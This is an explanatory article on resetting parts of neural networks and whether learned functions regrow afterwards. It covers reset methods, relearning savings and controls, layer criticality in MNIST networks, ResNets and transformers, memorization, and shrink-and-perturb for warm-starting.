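# Regrowth of learned functions after resetting part of a neural network

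## What is a partial reset, and what counts as regrowth?

A partial reset overwrites or damages some of what training stored in a neural network and leaves the rest. Regrowth is the return of a function, such as recognizing airplanes or reading Korean, during training after the reset. Researchers use partial resets to find out what different parts of a network contribute, to make networks smaller, to keep them able to learn from new data and, more recently, to remove things a network should not have learned. Removal works only if the function does not return during later training. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) repeatedly reset image classifiers during training. Accuracy dropped suddenly after each reset, then recovered quickly. It is hard to establish where such a recovery comes from.

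A neural network is made of units that each take in numbers, multiply them by weights, add up the results and pass on a new number. A layer is a group of units that work side by side and feed the next layer. Before training, software sets the weights in every layer to random values. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula scores how wrong its outputs are, and an algorithm computes the gradient, which is how that error would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error. Whatever the network learns, such as how to recognize airplanes, is stored in the values of the weights, usually spread across many of them.

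Engineers save copies of all the weights, called checkpoints, during training. For *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved one after every pass through the training data. Their checkpoint 0 holds the random weights from before training, so a layer can be reset to its exact starting values.

### The kinds of reset

| Kind of reset | What happens to the weights | What remains from training |
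|---|---|---|
| Re-initialization | Chosen layers return to the random values they had before training | All other layers, and their fit to those particular starting values |
| Re-randomization | Chosen layers receive new random draws from the starting distribution | All other layers |
| Rewinding | Chosen layers return to the values in a later checkpoint | All other layers, plus whatever the rewound layers had learned by that checkpoint |
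| Shrink-and-perturb | All weights shrink by a common factor, and random noise goes on top | A fainter, noisier copy of everything |
| Unit reset | Chosen units receive new random incoming weights, and their outgoing weights become zero | All other units |
| Pruning | Chosen weights or whole units drop out of the network | The surviving weights, and the choice of which ones survive |

Re-initialization, which restores a layer's starting values, and re-randomization, which draws new random ones, both discard everything the layer learned, since neither set of values contains anything from the training data. But the other layers adapted during training to a layer that began with the original values, so restoring those values can restore a partial match that new random draws cannot. Experiments that reset one layer at a time get sharply different results from the two methods. Zaidi and colleagues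 use "re-initialization" more broadly, for any rule that combines the current weights with new random draws, which includes what Zhang and colleagues call re-randomization. Zhang and colleagues also evaluate the network immediately after the reset, with no further training, so their method measures what a reset breaks but not whether it regrows.

Rewinding is most familiar from work on pruning. In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) train a network to the end, remove the smallest weights (or whole units), reset the remaining weights to their values from earlier in training, and retrain. Even a long rewind keeps some information from the end of training, because which weights remain depends on the finished network.

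Unit resets and shrink-and-perturb come mostly from research on plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data. In *Plasticine*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) group both with layer resets as the most direct way to restore plasticity. Ash and Adams proposed shrink-and-perturb in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) for networks whose training data arrive in installments. The method changes every weight but, at moderate settings, erases none completely.

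*Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) sets out a rule that several methods share for resetting single units. They score each unit's usefulness, then redraw the incoming weights of the low-scoring units and set their outgoing weights to zero. Sokar and colleagues, in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), tried random outgoing weights instead on five Atari games and got worse performance, because the new weights changed the network's output. This kind of reset has a disadvantage as a way of removing a function, because it selects the units that contribute least and is likely to spare the ones that produce a working function.

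### Losing a behavior and removing what produced it

A network can fail completely at a task after a reset and still contain most of what the task requires, because its output depends on every layer and one damaged layer is enough to ruin it. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a similar failure in an image network that lost its first task while training on later ones, without a reset. When the experimenters froze the existing layers and trained only a new output layer on the first task's data, accuracy recovered to 0.415, which is 75.7% of the original 0.548. A new output layer would presumably recover some accuracy even on top of layers never trained on the task, so the figure is not a clean measure of how much survived. It does show that failure at the output is weak evidence that the earlier layers have lost what the task requires.

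Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that networks with nearly the same outputs can relearn a function at very different speeds. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when both models trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since all three networks had behaved nearly the same before the Korean training, the difference in speed had to come from their weights.

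What would complete removal mean, then? Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition for facts. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the weights would be no different had the true answer been 1949, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the removal procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

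I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A skill like reading Korean has no single alternative answer to compare against, so the usual standard there is a network that never learned the skill. In neither case can anyone simply read the answer off the weights, and researchers fall back on a relearning test: train the network briefly on the removed material and see how fast the function returns.

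### Three sources of regrowth

If a function disappears after a reset and returns during later training, the network may have learned it again from the retraining data. If the data contain labeled airplanes, even a network with no earlier training will learn to recognize airplanes, so the function's return doesn't show what the reset left behind. Zaidi and colleagues retrained on the original data after every reset, so some of the recovery they saw must have come from relearning.

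The surviving weights may also have made the function easier to relearn. If a reset affects only the last layer, the earlier layers may still turn airplane pictures into signals quite unlike those for birds, so the new last layer only has to learn which signals go with which label. The network still learns this from data, but it has much less to learn and needs fewer steps or fewer examples.

Or training on other data may have brought the function back, with no example of it in the retraining set. This is spontaneous recovery, and Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found a striking instance. They took image classifiers and tried to remove the influence of a forget set, in one case a group of untypical airplane pictures, while preserving the influence of the remaining training pictures, the retain set. Removal brought accuracy on the forget set down to around 50%.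 Further training on the retain set alone then lifted it to nearly 100% for a range of removal methods. A network trained from scratch without the forget set stayed at 50%. (It does not score zero, because it has seen other airplanes and can classify some of the odd ones from those.)

Reteaching can be hard to distinguish from recovery through other data, since one piece of training material can reveal another. Deeb and Roger addressed this by choosing independent facts, so that learning some of them does not help a model guess the rest. They retrained language models on part of a removed set of facts and tested them on the other part. For knowledge that the models had acquired in their main training, at least 88% of the original accuracy returned, which reteaching cannot easily explain.

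More than one source can operate in the same experiment, and the learning curve of the reset network alone cannot separate them.

### Two controls

Deeb and Roger object to relearning time as a measure because it usually lacks a reliable baseline. Whether 100 steps is fast for a function to return depends on how long the function takes to learn from scratch and how much starting from any trained network would shorten that time. Measuring both requires two comparison networks.

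One control is a fresh network of the same design, with new random weights, that is trained in the same way as the reset network, using the same data, settings and number of steps. If it learns the function just as fast, the data are enough to explain the regrowth. If it learns more slowly, something the reset left in place is helping the reset network.

That something need not be a trace of the function, however. A trained image network has layers that pick out edges and textures, which help with almost any visual task, including tasks it was never trained on. The never-taught control is a network trained from scratch on everything except the function, then given the same reset and retraining. It also has these general-purpose layers, so if the reset network still relearns faster, a general head start no longer explains the gap. The same control gives the right baseline when the retraining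 data leave the function out, as in the airplane experiment, where a final accuracy of 50% would not have been a sign of regrowth.

Researchers must judge how closely to match the never-taught control, and their choice affects the conclusion. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognizers on German and then on French until the German had effectively vanished from their output. On returning to German, these networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had trained only on French. To test whether any early change of language would have helped, the researchers also trained networks on English and then French. The German-first networks beat those by 12.8%, so most of the advantage came from German in particular.

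Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, matched the training histories even more closely, using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium." In the control condition, a language model was trained on other sentences containing the two names, but none that linked them. In another condition, it was taught a wrong element for Myrorak. After later training made the model partly forget the facts, it relearned the correct link faster if it had learned that link before. Having learned a wrong answer to the same question gave no detectable advantage over the control. With a looser control, faster relearning could have come from familiarity with the names or the question rather than memory of the fact.

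### Savings

The standard measure of a relearning advantage goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 that material he seemed to have forgotten took less time to learn again. For a reset network, choose a target score and count the training steps each network needs to reach it:

savings = (steps for the fresh network − steps for the reset network) ÷ steps for the fresh network

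If the fresh network needs 1,000 steps and the reset network needs 100, savings are (1,000 − 100) ÷ 1,000 = 0.9. A value of 0 means the surviving weights did not speed up learning. A negative value means the reset network was slower than the fresh one, which can happen when the surviving weights interfere with learning.

Suppose the never-taught control needs 400 steps. Its savings against the fresh network are 0.6, so general training accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9, and only the remaining 0.3 reflects having learned this function before. Dividing by the never-taught network's steps instead gives (400 − 100) ÷ 400 = 0.75. Both figures are valid but measure different things, so savings from different papers are rarely comparable without checking the reference. Plantinga and colleagues report 14.3% relative to networks that were never exposed but otherwise trained. Zhou reports savings of about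 18%, or 0.69 of a training step, relative to the roughly four steps the model needed for facts it had never seen. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a related score, the Anamnesis Index, that runs in the opposite direction, so values near 1 indicate effective removal and values far below 1 indicate that information remains.

A partially reset network can show savings simply because it starts with a higher score. Suppose the target is 90% accuracy, and a fresh network improves at a steady rate from 10% to 90% in 1,000 steps. If the reset network starts at 50% and improves at the same rate, it reaches the target in 500 steps. The formula then gives savings of 0.5, even though the reset network learns no faster than the fresh one. The 50% accuracy may well be a real remnant of the function, but it was measurable before retraining and is not evidence of a hidden trace that speeds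 up learning.

This problem was substantial in Zhou's study. When relearning began, the once-learned facts still had a head start of 0.38 to 0.43 on the study's log-odds scale, which was larger than the relearning advantage (0.177). Zhou calculated the advantage as a difference in gains, with each history measured from its own starting level. But the size of an early gain can depend on the starting level, and a network near the top of the scale has little room to improve. Zhou therefore also compared histories at matched starting levels. The advantage remained, though Zhou does not claim that the adjustment removed every difference in starting behavior.

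Weight size can have a similar effect. Weights tend to grow during training, and larger weights can speed up the next round of learning whatever they encode. In one experiment, *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) trained a network on images of random pixels, then reset everything except its fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The kept weights gave a substantial advantage on the next task, but rescaling them to cancel their growth nearly eliminated it. When only the convolutional layers, which scan an image patch by patch, were kept, rescaling weakened the advantage but did not eliminate it. A never-taught control can reveal the effect of weight size if its weights have grown about as much, but a fresh network cannot, because its weights are still small.

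## Which layers can be reset without harm, and what does that show?

Researchers first reset layers to study generalization rather than forgetting. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why networks with more than enough weights to memorize their training examples still do well on new data. If resetting some layers of a trained network to their random starting values did no harm, the network would in effect be much smaller than its weight count suggests.

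Write θ(0) for a layer's weights before training and θ(T) for its weights at the end. Re-initializing the second layer of a four-layer network gives the mixture

θ₁(T), θ₂(0), θ₃(T), θ₄(T).

Zhang and colleagues measured the mixed network's error on test pictures without any retraining, then did the same for each of the other layers. They also tried re-randomization and rewinding. They call a layer robust if resetting it barely affects performance and critical if it ruins performance. (The 2019 preprint uses "ambient" instead of "robust", which first appears in the version published in 2022.) They set no numerical threshold between the two because they found the contrast sharp enough without one.

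The simplest network tested classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has three fully connected layers of 256 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. Re-randomizing any of the four layers reduced accuracy to chance, about 10%. Under re-initialization, only the first layer was critical. Returning any of the other three to its starting values had little effect on accuracy.

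*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) repeated the test on 100 larger MNIST networks, each with five layers of 512 units plus an output layer. Average accuracy before any reset was 96.8%. Re-initializing the first layer lowered it by 39.9 percentage points, while re-initializing the third, fourth or fifth lowered it by 1.4 to 1.9. The broad pattern is the same as in the 2019 paper, but the division between critical and non-critical layers is less clean than that paper suggests. Accuracy was still about 57% after the critical first layer was reset, far above guessing, and resetting the second layer or the output layer caused intermediate losses of 6.3 and 7.0 points.

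Even the robust layers affected the network's output. Re-initializing the fifth layer left about 96% of the network's predictions unchanged but noticeably shifted the probabilities behind them. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest probability, so it can stay the same despite these shifts.

### Why a collapse does not prove removal

In the 100 MNIST networks, returning the third layer to its initial values lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, while giving it new random values lowered accuracy by 86.6 points. Both resets erase everything the layer learned, so the difference must come from how well the replacement values fit the surrounding layers.

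Mason-Williams and colleagues traced part of this fit to the signs of the weights. The networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted inputs add up to a negative number, so the signs of the weights strongly influence which units are active for a given picture. The researchers re-randomized a layer but gave each weight the sign it had before training. Accuracy was better than after ordinary re-randomization, and the layer's outputs were closer to the original ones. Training had apparently kept many of the pathways set up by the random starting values, and the later layers had learned to use them.

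A drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how much a reset removed. One reset of the third layer left accuracy at about 95%, and the other left it at about 10%. If accuracy tracked the knowledge of digits left in the weights, the two figures would be close.

Re-randomizing any single layer also reduced these networks to guessing, probably because the output depends on all six layers fitting together. If a collapse meant that the reset layer had contained the skill, each of the six would have to contain the whole skill. After a reset of the first layer, the other five keep their trained weights, and putting the trained first layer back would restore the full 96.8%.

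Resetting a critical layer erases what it had learned, which the network was using. But how much training the network would need to perform the task again depends largely on what the other layers contain.

### Plain stacks and skip connections

When Zhang and colleagues widened the layers of networks trained on MNIST, re-initializing the layers above the first did less harm. They suggest that a network with spare capacity can do an easy task mostly with its first layer, while the later layers act as random projections, which mix their inputs arbitrarily but still keep different digits apart. The effect of width was weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes that are harder to tell apart.

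The position of the critical layers also depends on the network's design. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones. On CIFAR-10, they had more critical layers than the MNIST network, but these were again the layers nearest the input, and the upper layers were robust.

ResNets consist of blocks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a block is reset to random weights, its input still gets through, with some noise added. The blocks are grouped into stages, and the image's resolution drops from one stage to the next. The first block of a stage has to change the shape of the signal, so its skip connection cannot pass the input along unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found critical layers spread across the stages of these networks rather than concentrated near the input. Within a single stage, the pattern resembled that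 of a small VGG network.

They reset one residual block at a time and averaged the resulting test errors:

| Network | CIFAR-10: intact | CIFAR-10: one block reset | ImageNet: intact | ImageNet: one block reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ResNet101 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 32.78% | 33.84% |
| ResNet152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 31.74% | 32.42% |

The number in each name is the network's depth in layers, and any one block matters less in a deeper network. Resets increase the error more on ImageNet, the harder task, which has photographs in a thousand classes. The averages somewhat understate the effect of resets because they leave out the first block of every stage, where the skip connection gives less protection. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation across blocks was 5.36 points, larger than the average increase in error, so some blocks must have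 mattered far more than others.

Robust residual blocks also tolerated re-randomization, unlike the layers of the MNIST network. The ResNets' output layer, which has no skip connection, tolerated only a reset to its original values. The difference between the two kinds of reset therefore depends on the network's architecture. Where a skip connection carries most of the signal, it matters much less which random values the block contains.

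### Resetting several layers together

Layers that can each be reset without much harm may not be safe to reset together. Zhang and colleagues tested an MNIST network with five 256-unit layers and an output layer. Every layer above the first was robust by itself, but resetting them all at once did severe damage. Resetting alternate layers worked much better. In ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, resetting all the robust blocks together also gave poor results, but a different grouping allowed them to reset about half the layers with much less damage.

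Two mechanisms could explain why resetting alternating layers does less harm than resetting neighboring ones, though the experiments do not establish either. The first is that a reset layer distorts the signal a little, and a trained layer directly after it may still be able to use the distorted signal. If the next layer is also random, the distortion grows before it reaches a trained layer. The second is that two neighboring layers may do partly the same work, so the network can do without either one as long as the other remains.

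In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets from scratch with the same blocks, all but the first in each stage, frozen at their random starting values. For ResNet152, error on CIFAR-10 was 9.17%, compared with 8.54% when every block was trained, and error on ImageNet was 35.75%, compared with 31.74%. These blocks therefore hardly need to learn anything, at least for CIFAR-10. But when they were trained, the other layers came to rely on what these blocks had collectively learned, and resetting all of these blocks did much more damage than never training them.

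A robust layer may still have learned something. Resetting it removes little of the function because the function does not depend on what that layer learned as long as the other layers are intact. The layer may hold a duplicate, or a small part of something spread over many layers, and resetting one layer at a time will miss both. Resetting a single robust layer is therefore close to useless for removing a function, and the effect of resetting several cannot be predicted by adding up the individual results.

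### Can the weights reveal which layers are critical?

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, how much a layer changed during training did not reliably show whether it was critical. They compared each layer's robustness to resetting with its distance from its starting weights, measured as both the typical change per weight and the largest change to any single weight. On MNIST, neither measure was clearly related to robustness. In VGG16, the typical change was smaller in the robust upper layers, but some individual weights in those layers had changed a great deal. ResNet50 showed a weak link, which became unclear when the researchers trained it with two common additions: weight decay, which restrains the weights, and batch normalization, which stabilizes the signals between layers.

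For many layers in these last networks, a reset to the starting values did less harm than a reset to the checkpoint after one pass through the data, even though the later checkpoint contains some learning. On CIFAR-10, the first pass had moved a few layers farther from their starting weights than they were at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that large early changes to the weights are responsible, although this explanation did not clearly fit ImageNet.

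There is a simple mathematical reason not to expect much of distance. Take a two-layer ReLU network whose units have no constant terms:

output = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)

Multiplying every weight in W₁ by 10 and dividing every weight in W₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input x, but puts the first layer much farther from its starting values. If the first layer is then re-initialized in both versions, the rescaled network's outputs are a tenth the size of the other's, so the highest-scoring class is the same. The two networks therefore have the same accuracy both before and after the reset, even though their first layers were at very different distances from their starting values. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this rescaling to rule out several other weight statistics as signs of a well-trained layer. They also tested a statistic that rescaling does not affect, an exponent α that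 describes the spread of a weight matrix's eigenvalues. In their MNIST networks, α had almost no correlation with accuracy after a reset (−0.05 on average).

In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) looked for a better measure of module criticality. Their modules are single convolutions or linear layers, smaller than the residual blocks that Zhang and colleagues reset. Re-initializing most modules in ResNet18 made little difference, but one convolution in the second stage was critical. The pattern persisted with a different initialization scheme and training algorithm. Neither the distance of a module's weights from their initial values nor the spectrum of its weight matrix separated the critical modules from the rest.

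So they turned from the weights alone to the network's errors along the way back. For one module, with all others fixed at their trained values, they define a line between start and finish:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ(0) + α · θ(T)

(This α is a position on the line and has nothing to do with the exponent above.) At α = 1 the module is fully trained, and at α = 0 it is back at its starting values. They also add random noise of size σ to the weights, to find out how precisely the module has to stay on the line. Module criticality is the smallest value of

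α² · ‖θ(T) − θ(0)‖² ÷ σ²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen threshold, where ‖θ(T) − θ(0)‖ is the distance between the trained and starting weights. The score is low if the module can go most of the way back and tolerates a lot of noise there.

Suppose two modules have each moved a distance of 10. One can go back to α = 0.1 with noise of 0.5, so its score is 0.01 × 100 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The other can only go back to α = 0.8 with noise of 0.1, so its score is 0.64 × 100 ÷ 0.01 = 6,400. They would be equal if measured by distance alone. The measure also gives a degree instead of a yes-or-no label, which is useful because a module that can't be completely reset without harm may still tolerate a partial reset. In ResNet18, the error rose steadily as modules moved back toward their starting values.

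Chatterji and colleagues added up the criticality scores of all modules and used the total to rank nine network designs by how much worse they did on new pictures than on training pictures. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement with the true ranking was 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Ranking by the total distance of the weights from their starting values was less accurate, scoring 0.38 and 0.33. Total criticality is still imprecise. VGG11 had the lowest total on CIFAR-100 but generalized worse than every design except the two fully connected ones. The measure also requires training data and the starting weights, so it cannot identify critical modules from the trained weights alone.

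### Memorized examples

Average accuracy is a coarse test of removal when the goal is to make a network forget a few particular examples and keep everything else. Several earlier studies located memorized examples in the last layers, on the view that early layers learn general patterns and late layers store exceptions. If that were right, resetting the last layers would be a natural way to delete those examples.

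In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested the idea by giving 10% of the training pictures random wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing them. They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer for 50 passes through the data, saved a checkpoint after each pass, and rewound one layer or group of layers at a time. Then they measured accuracy separately on the correctly labeled and the mislabeled training pictures.

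Rewinding the final layers had little effect on the memorized labels. The networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until about the 30th pass. Yet individual layers could be rewound to checkpoints from before then, and the finished network still gave the wrong labels it had memorized. The network had not yet learned most of these labels at those checkpoints, so what the other layers learned afterward was enough to produce them.

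Some layers did matter for the memorized pictures, but their depth differed between the three designs, and mostly the same layers mattered for correctly labeled pictures. A drop in memorized labels after rewinding one of these layers is therefore poor evidence that the memories were stored there, for the same reason that re-randomizing a layer of the MNIST network reveals little about where it stores digits. Maini and colleagues found a similar result without false labels, using real CIFAR-10 pictures so untypical that a network has to memorize them.

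Memorization was more concentrated at the level of single units. Maini and colleagues searched for the smallest set of units or channels whose removal would change a given prediction. The average was 5.1 for mislabeled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones. The few units involved in memorizing a mislabeled picture were scattered over many layers, which would explain why resetting a layer is an imprecise way to remove memorized labels. Any one layer contains only some of those units, along with many others that the rest of the task needs. The researchers warn that unlearning specific layers may not make a network forget. They also found that, for most layers, the network produced the wrong labels again after the layer was reset and retrained on correctly labeled pictures alone.

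### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are made of blocks. In each block, an attention part moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running signal through skip connections, so ResNets are a better guide than the MNIST network to the effects of resetting layers in a language model.

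Re-initialization is rarely possible for language models, since most developers do not publish the starting weights. Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, is an exception. Mason-Williams and colleagues reset its weight matrices one at a time and measured how often the model predicted the next piece of text correctly. They also re-randomized matrices in two sizes of GPT-2. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the model's blocks where a matrix occurs in each of them:

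| Matrix reset | Pythia-1B, re-initialized | Pythia-1B, re-randomized | GPT-2, re-randomized | GPT-2 Large, re-randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 47.7 | 39.1 | 43.9 |
| Attention, input | 42.2 | 41.6 | 36.5 | 43.6 |
| Attention, output | 42.7 | 42.4 | 35.4 | 43.0 |
| Feed-forward, first | 33.3 | 32.2 | 34.9 | 41.8 |
| Feed-forward, second | 41.1 | 41.0 | 35.4 | 42.4 |

In Pythia the two kinds of reset differ by about a point at most, as the 2019 results on robust residual blocks would suggest. The original starting values hardly matter here, although they determined the outcome in the MNIST networks. Resetting the first feed-forward matrix removes nearly a third of the accuracy, so Mason-Williams and colleagues' description of accuracy as typically preserved seems generous for that matrix. The averages also hide large differences between blocks. GPT-2 Large lost much less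 than the smaller GPT-2, which fits the older finding that spare capacity makes individual layers dispensable. However, Pythia is larger still and lost more than either.

Skip connections do not guarantee robustness. When the same researchers re-randomized single convolutions in ResNet34 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.3% to an average of 36.4% for the second convolution in each block and 2.5% for the first. A vision transformer with 79.1% accuracy on the same images fared better, losing less than two points when they re-randomized an attention matrix and about 26 for the first matrix of a feed-forward layer.

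The old rule that the critical layers are near the input is only partly true. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports on resetting one whole feed-forward part at a time in a 12-block GPT-2, without retraining. The first block was unusually sensitive, and the deeper ones were more resilient. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in DistilBERT, a small language model adapted to pick out names in text. Randomizing its early layers hurt more than randomizing its late ones.

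Experiments that delete blocks give more mixed results. They differ slightly from reset experiments, because a deleted block adds nothing to the signal while a reset block adds noise. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other had a barely noticeable effect. *Transformer Layers as Painters* found that both the lower and the final layers differed from a surprisingly uniform middle. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found large differences among the middle layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers. Deleting layer 11 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by more than 63,000%, while deleting layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%. A third of the model's layers were redundant. Language models therefore also show the unevenness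 that Zhang and colleagues found, but the critical layers have to be located by measurement in each model.

The most damaging reset in the GPT-2 experiments was of the position embedding, a table of numbers that marks where each word stands in the text and contains very little knowledge of language. When Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomized it in GPT-2 Large, accuracy fell from 43.9% to 8.9%, even though they left all the attention and feed-forward weights unchanged.

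## What does shrink-and-perturb keep, and what does it erase?

Ash and Adams designed shrink-and-perturb to make a trained network easier to train further without losing what it had learned. That is nearly the opposite of making a network forget, even though shrink-and-perturb changes the whole network rather than resetting a few layers.

### The warm-start problem

A warm start is meant to avoid the waste of retraining from scratch each time new data arrive. It continues training from the last round's weights on the enlarged dataset. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* reports that this produces worse networks than training from scratch. Ash and Adams trained an 18-layer ResNet on half of CIFAR-10 until it stopped improving, then on the whole set. It reached 51.7% accuracy on held-out images, while a network trained on the whole set from random weights reached 56.2%. With Adam, a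 training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%.

The warm-started network fitted its training pictures as well as the fresh one but generalized worse. A few passes through the half set were enough to cause this. Logistic regression, a one-layer method, was barely affected.

Some combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and batch size closed the gap, but these runs took about as long as starting afresh. The networks that generalized well also had final weights that correlated little with their starting weights. Ash and Adams took this as a sign that the networks had lost what they had learned in the first round of training. Ash and Adams wanted the accuracy of a fresh start while benefiting from the earlier training.

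Researchers still disagree about how general the problem is. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* found no harm from warm starts under standard training schemes, which include data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures). Ash and Adams used no augmentation in their main experiments. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, still found a gap with augmentation, but after a much harsher first round, in which the networks saw a tenth of the pictures and half the labels were random. Network size may also matter. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that small GPT-style models lose plasticity when they train on one language after another, and that the effect is weaker at 314 million weights than at 5 million for the same length of training.

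### Why shrinking preserves the predictions

The rule for each weight is

new weight = λ × old weight + noise,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With λ = 1 and no noise, this is a plain warm start. With λ = 0, only random weights remain.

For one kind of network, it is easy to prove that shrinking alone changes no prediction. Take a ReLU network with L layers and no biases (the constant terms that units add to their inputs) or batch normalization:

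output = W_L · ReLU(W_(L−1) · … ReLU(W₁ · x))

Since a ReLU unit only cuts off negative values, multiplying its input by a positive λ multiplies its output by λ:

ReLU(λz) = λ · ReLU(z)

Now shrink every weight matrix by λ and follow the signal. The first layer's output, h₁ = ReLU(W₁ · x), becomes

ReLU(λW₁ · x) = λh₁.

The second layer also has shrunken weights, and it receives this shrunken signal:

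ReLU(λW₂ · λh₁) = λ² · ReLU(W₂ · h₁)

Each further layer adds another factor of λ, so the final scores are λ^L times the original ones. This factor is positive and the same for every class, so the same class still has the highest score and is predicted.

Suppose a network has three layers and gives two classes the scores 4 and 0. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 0.5³ = 0.125, and the scores become 0.5 and 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the first class

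e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 98% before shrinking, and

e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + 1) ≈ 62% afterward.

The network makes the same prediction with much less confidence, so λ does not measure how much of the learned function remains. In this idealized network, even λ = 0.01 would leave every prediction intact, and multiplying the weights by 100 would restore the original network.

The proof doesn't hold for networks with biases. In the second layer, the incoming signal is multiplied by λ², but the layer's own bias is multiplied only by λ, so the bias becomes 1/λ times as large relative to the signal. This imbalance grows with depth. But Ash and Adams found that a small fully connected network with biases lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 only when λ was below 0.6. A ResNet lost accuracy only under extreme shrinking, because batch normalization rescales the signals between layers and can compensate for smaller weights.

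Bonifazi, Chalas and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?*, got a very different result from a ResNet of the same depth. After they applied λ = 0.6 and a little noise, its accuracy on the first half of the data collapsed. The noise may explain the difference, since Ash and Adams only shrank the weights in their tolerance test. Another possible reason is that batch normalization relies on stored averages of past signals, which no longer fit the network once its weights have shrunk. After training on the full dataset, the network still outperformed an ordinary warm start. That dataset includes the first half, so the recovery alone doesn't show how much had survived.

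### What the noise does

Noise damages the learned function in a way that uniform shrinking does not, because it changes the weights relative to one another. Ash and Adams tested it without shrinking, on a ResNet trained first on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it:

| Noise added before the second round (standard deviation) | Held-out accuracy | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 13.6 |
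| 0.00001 | 49.9% | 14.6 |
| 0.0001 | 52.9% | 16.5 |
| 0.001 | 53.5% | 38.0 |
| 0.01 | 54.4% | 165.3 |
| Fresh start instead | 55.2% | 34.0 |

Of the warm-started networks, those given the most noise were the most accurate, but they took nearly five times as long to train as a network started from scratch and were still slightly less accurate. By contrast, adding a small amount of noise after shrinking the weights shortened training and often improved accuracy.

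How much the noise erases depends on its size relative to the shrunken weights and on how many weights carry a learned pattern. If a unit has 1,000 weights of size 1 and an input matches them perfectly, every term in the weighted sum is +1 and the total is 1,000. Multiplying the weights by 0.4 reduces the total to 400. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than twice the size of the remaining weights, is then added to each weight. The noise terms have random signs and largely cancel, so they typically change the total by only about √1,000 ≈ 32. The unit still responds strongly to its pattern, even though each weight is now mostly noise.

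If the pattern involves only 10 of the 1,000 inputs, its contribution after shrinking is 4, far smaller than the noise of about 32 from all the active inputs. Noise should therefore erase patterns stored in a few weights first and spare those spread over many. Real patterns are less tidy, but the arithmetic shows why a network can still work after noise that is large compared with each individual weight. It also gives a reason to expect noise and uniform decay to affect later relearning differently.

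### Why a weakened network can learn better

Ash and Adams suggest that shrinking helps by balancing the gradients from old and new data. A warm-started network already classifies the old pictures correctly and confidently, so they produce almost no gradient, and the new pictures dominate training.

In the two-class example, suppose the network correctly assigns an old picture to the first class with 98% probability, and a new picture gets the same scores but belongs to the second class. The error signal at the output is the difference between the predicted and the correct probability, which is 0.02 for the old picture and 0.98 for the new one. Before rounding, the new picture's signal is about 55 times as strong. After shrinking, the errors are 0.38 and 0.62, a ratio of only 1.6. The network still assigns a higher probability to the first class for both pictures, but the old picture now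 contributes substantially to the next update.

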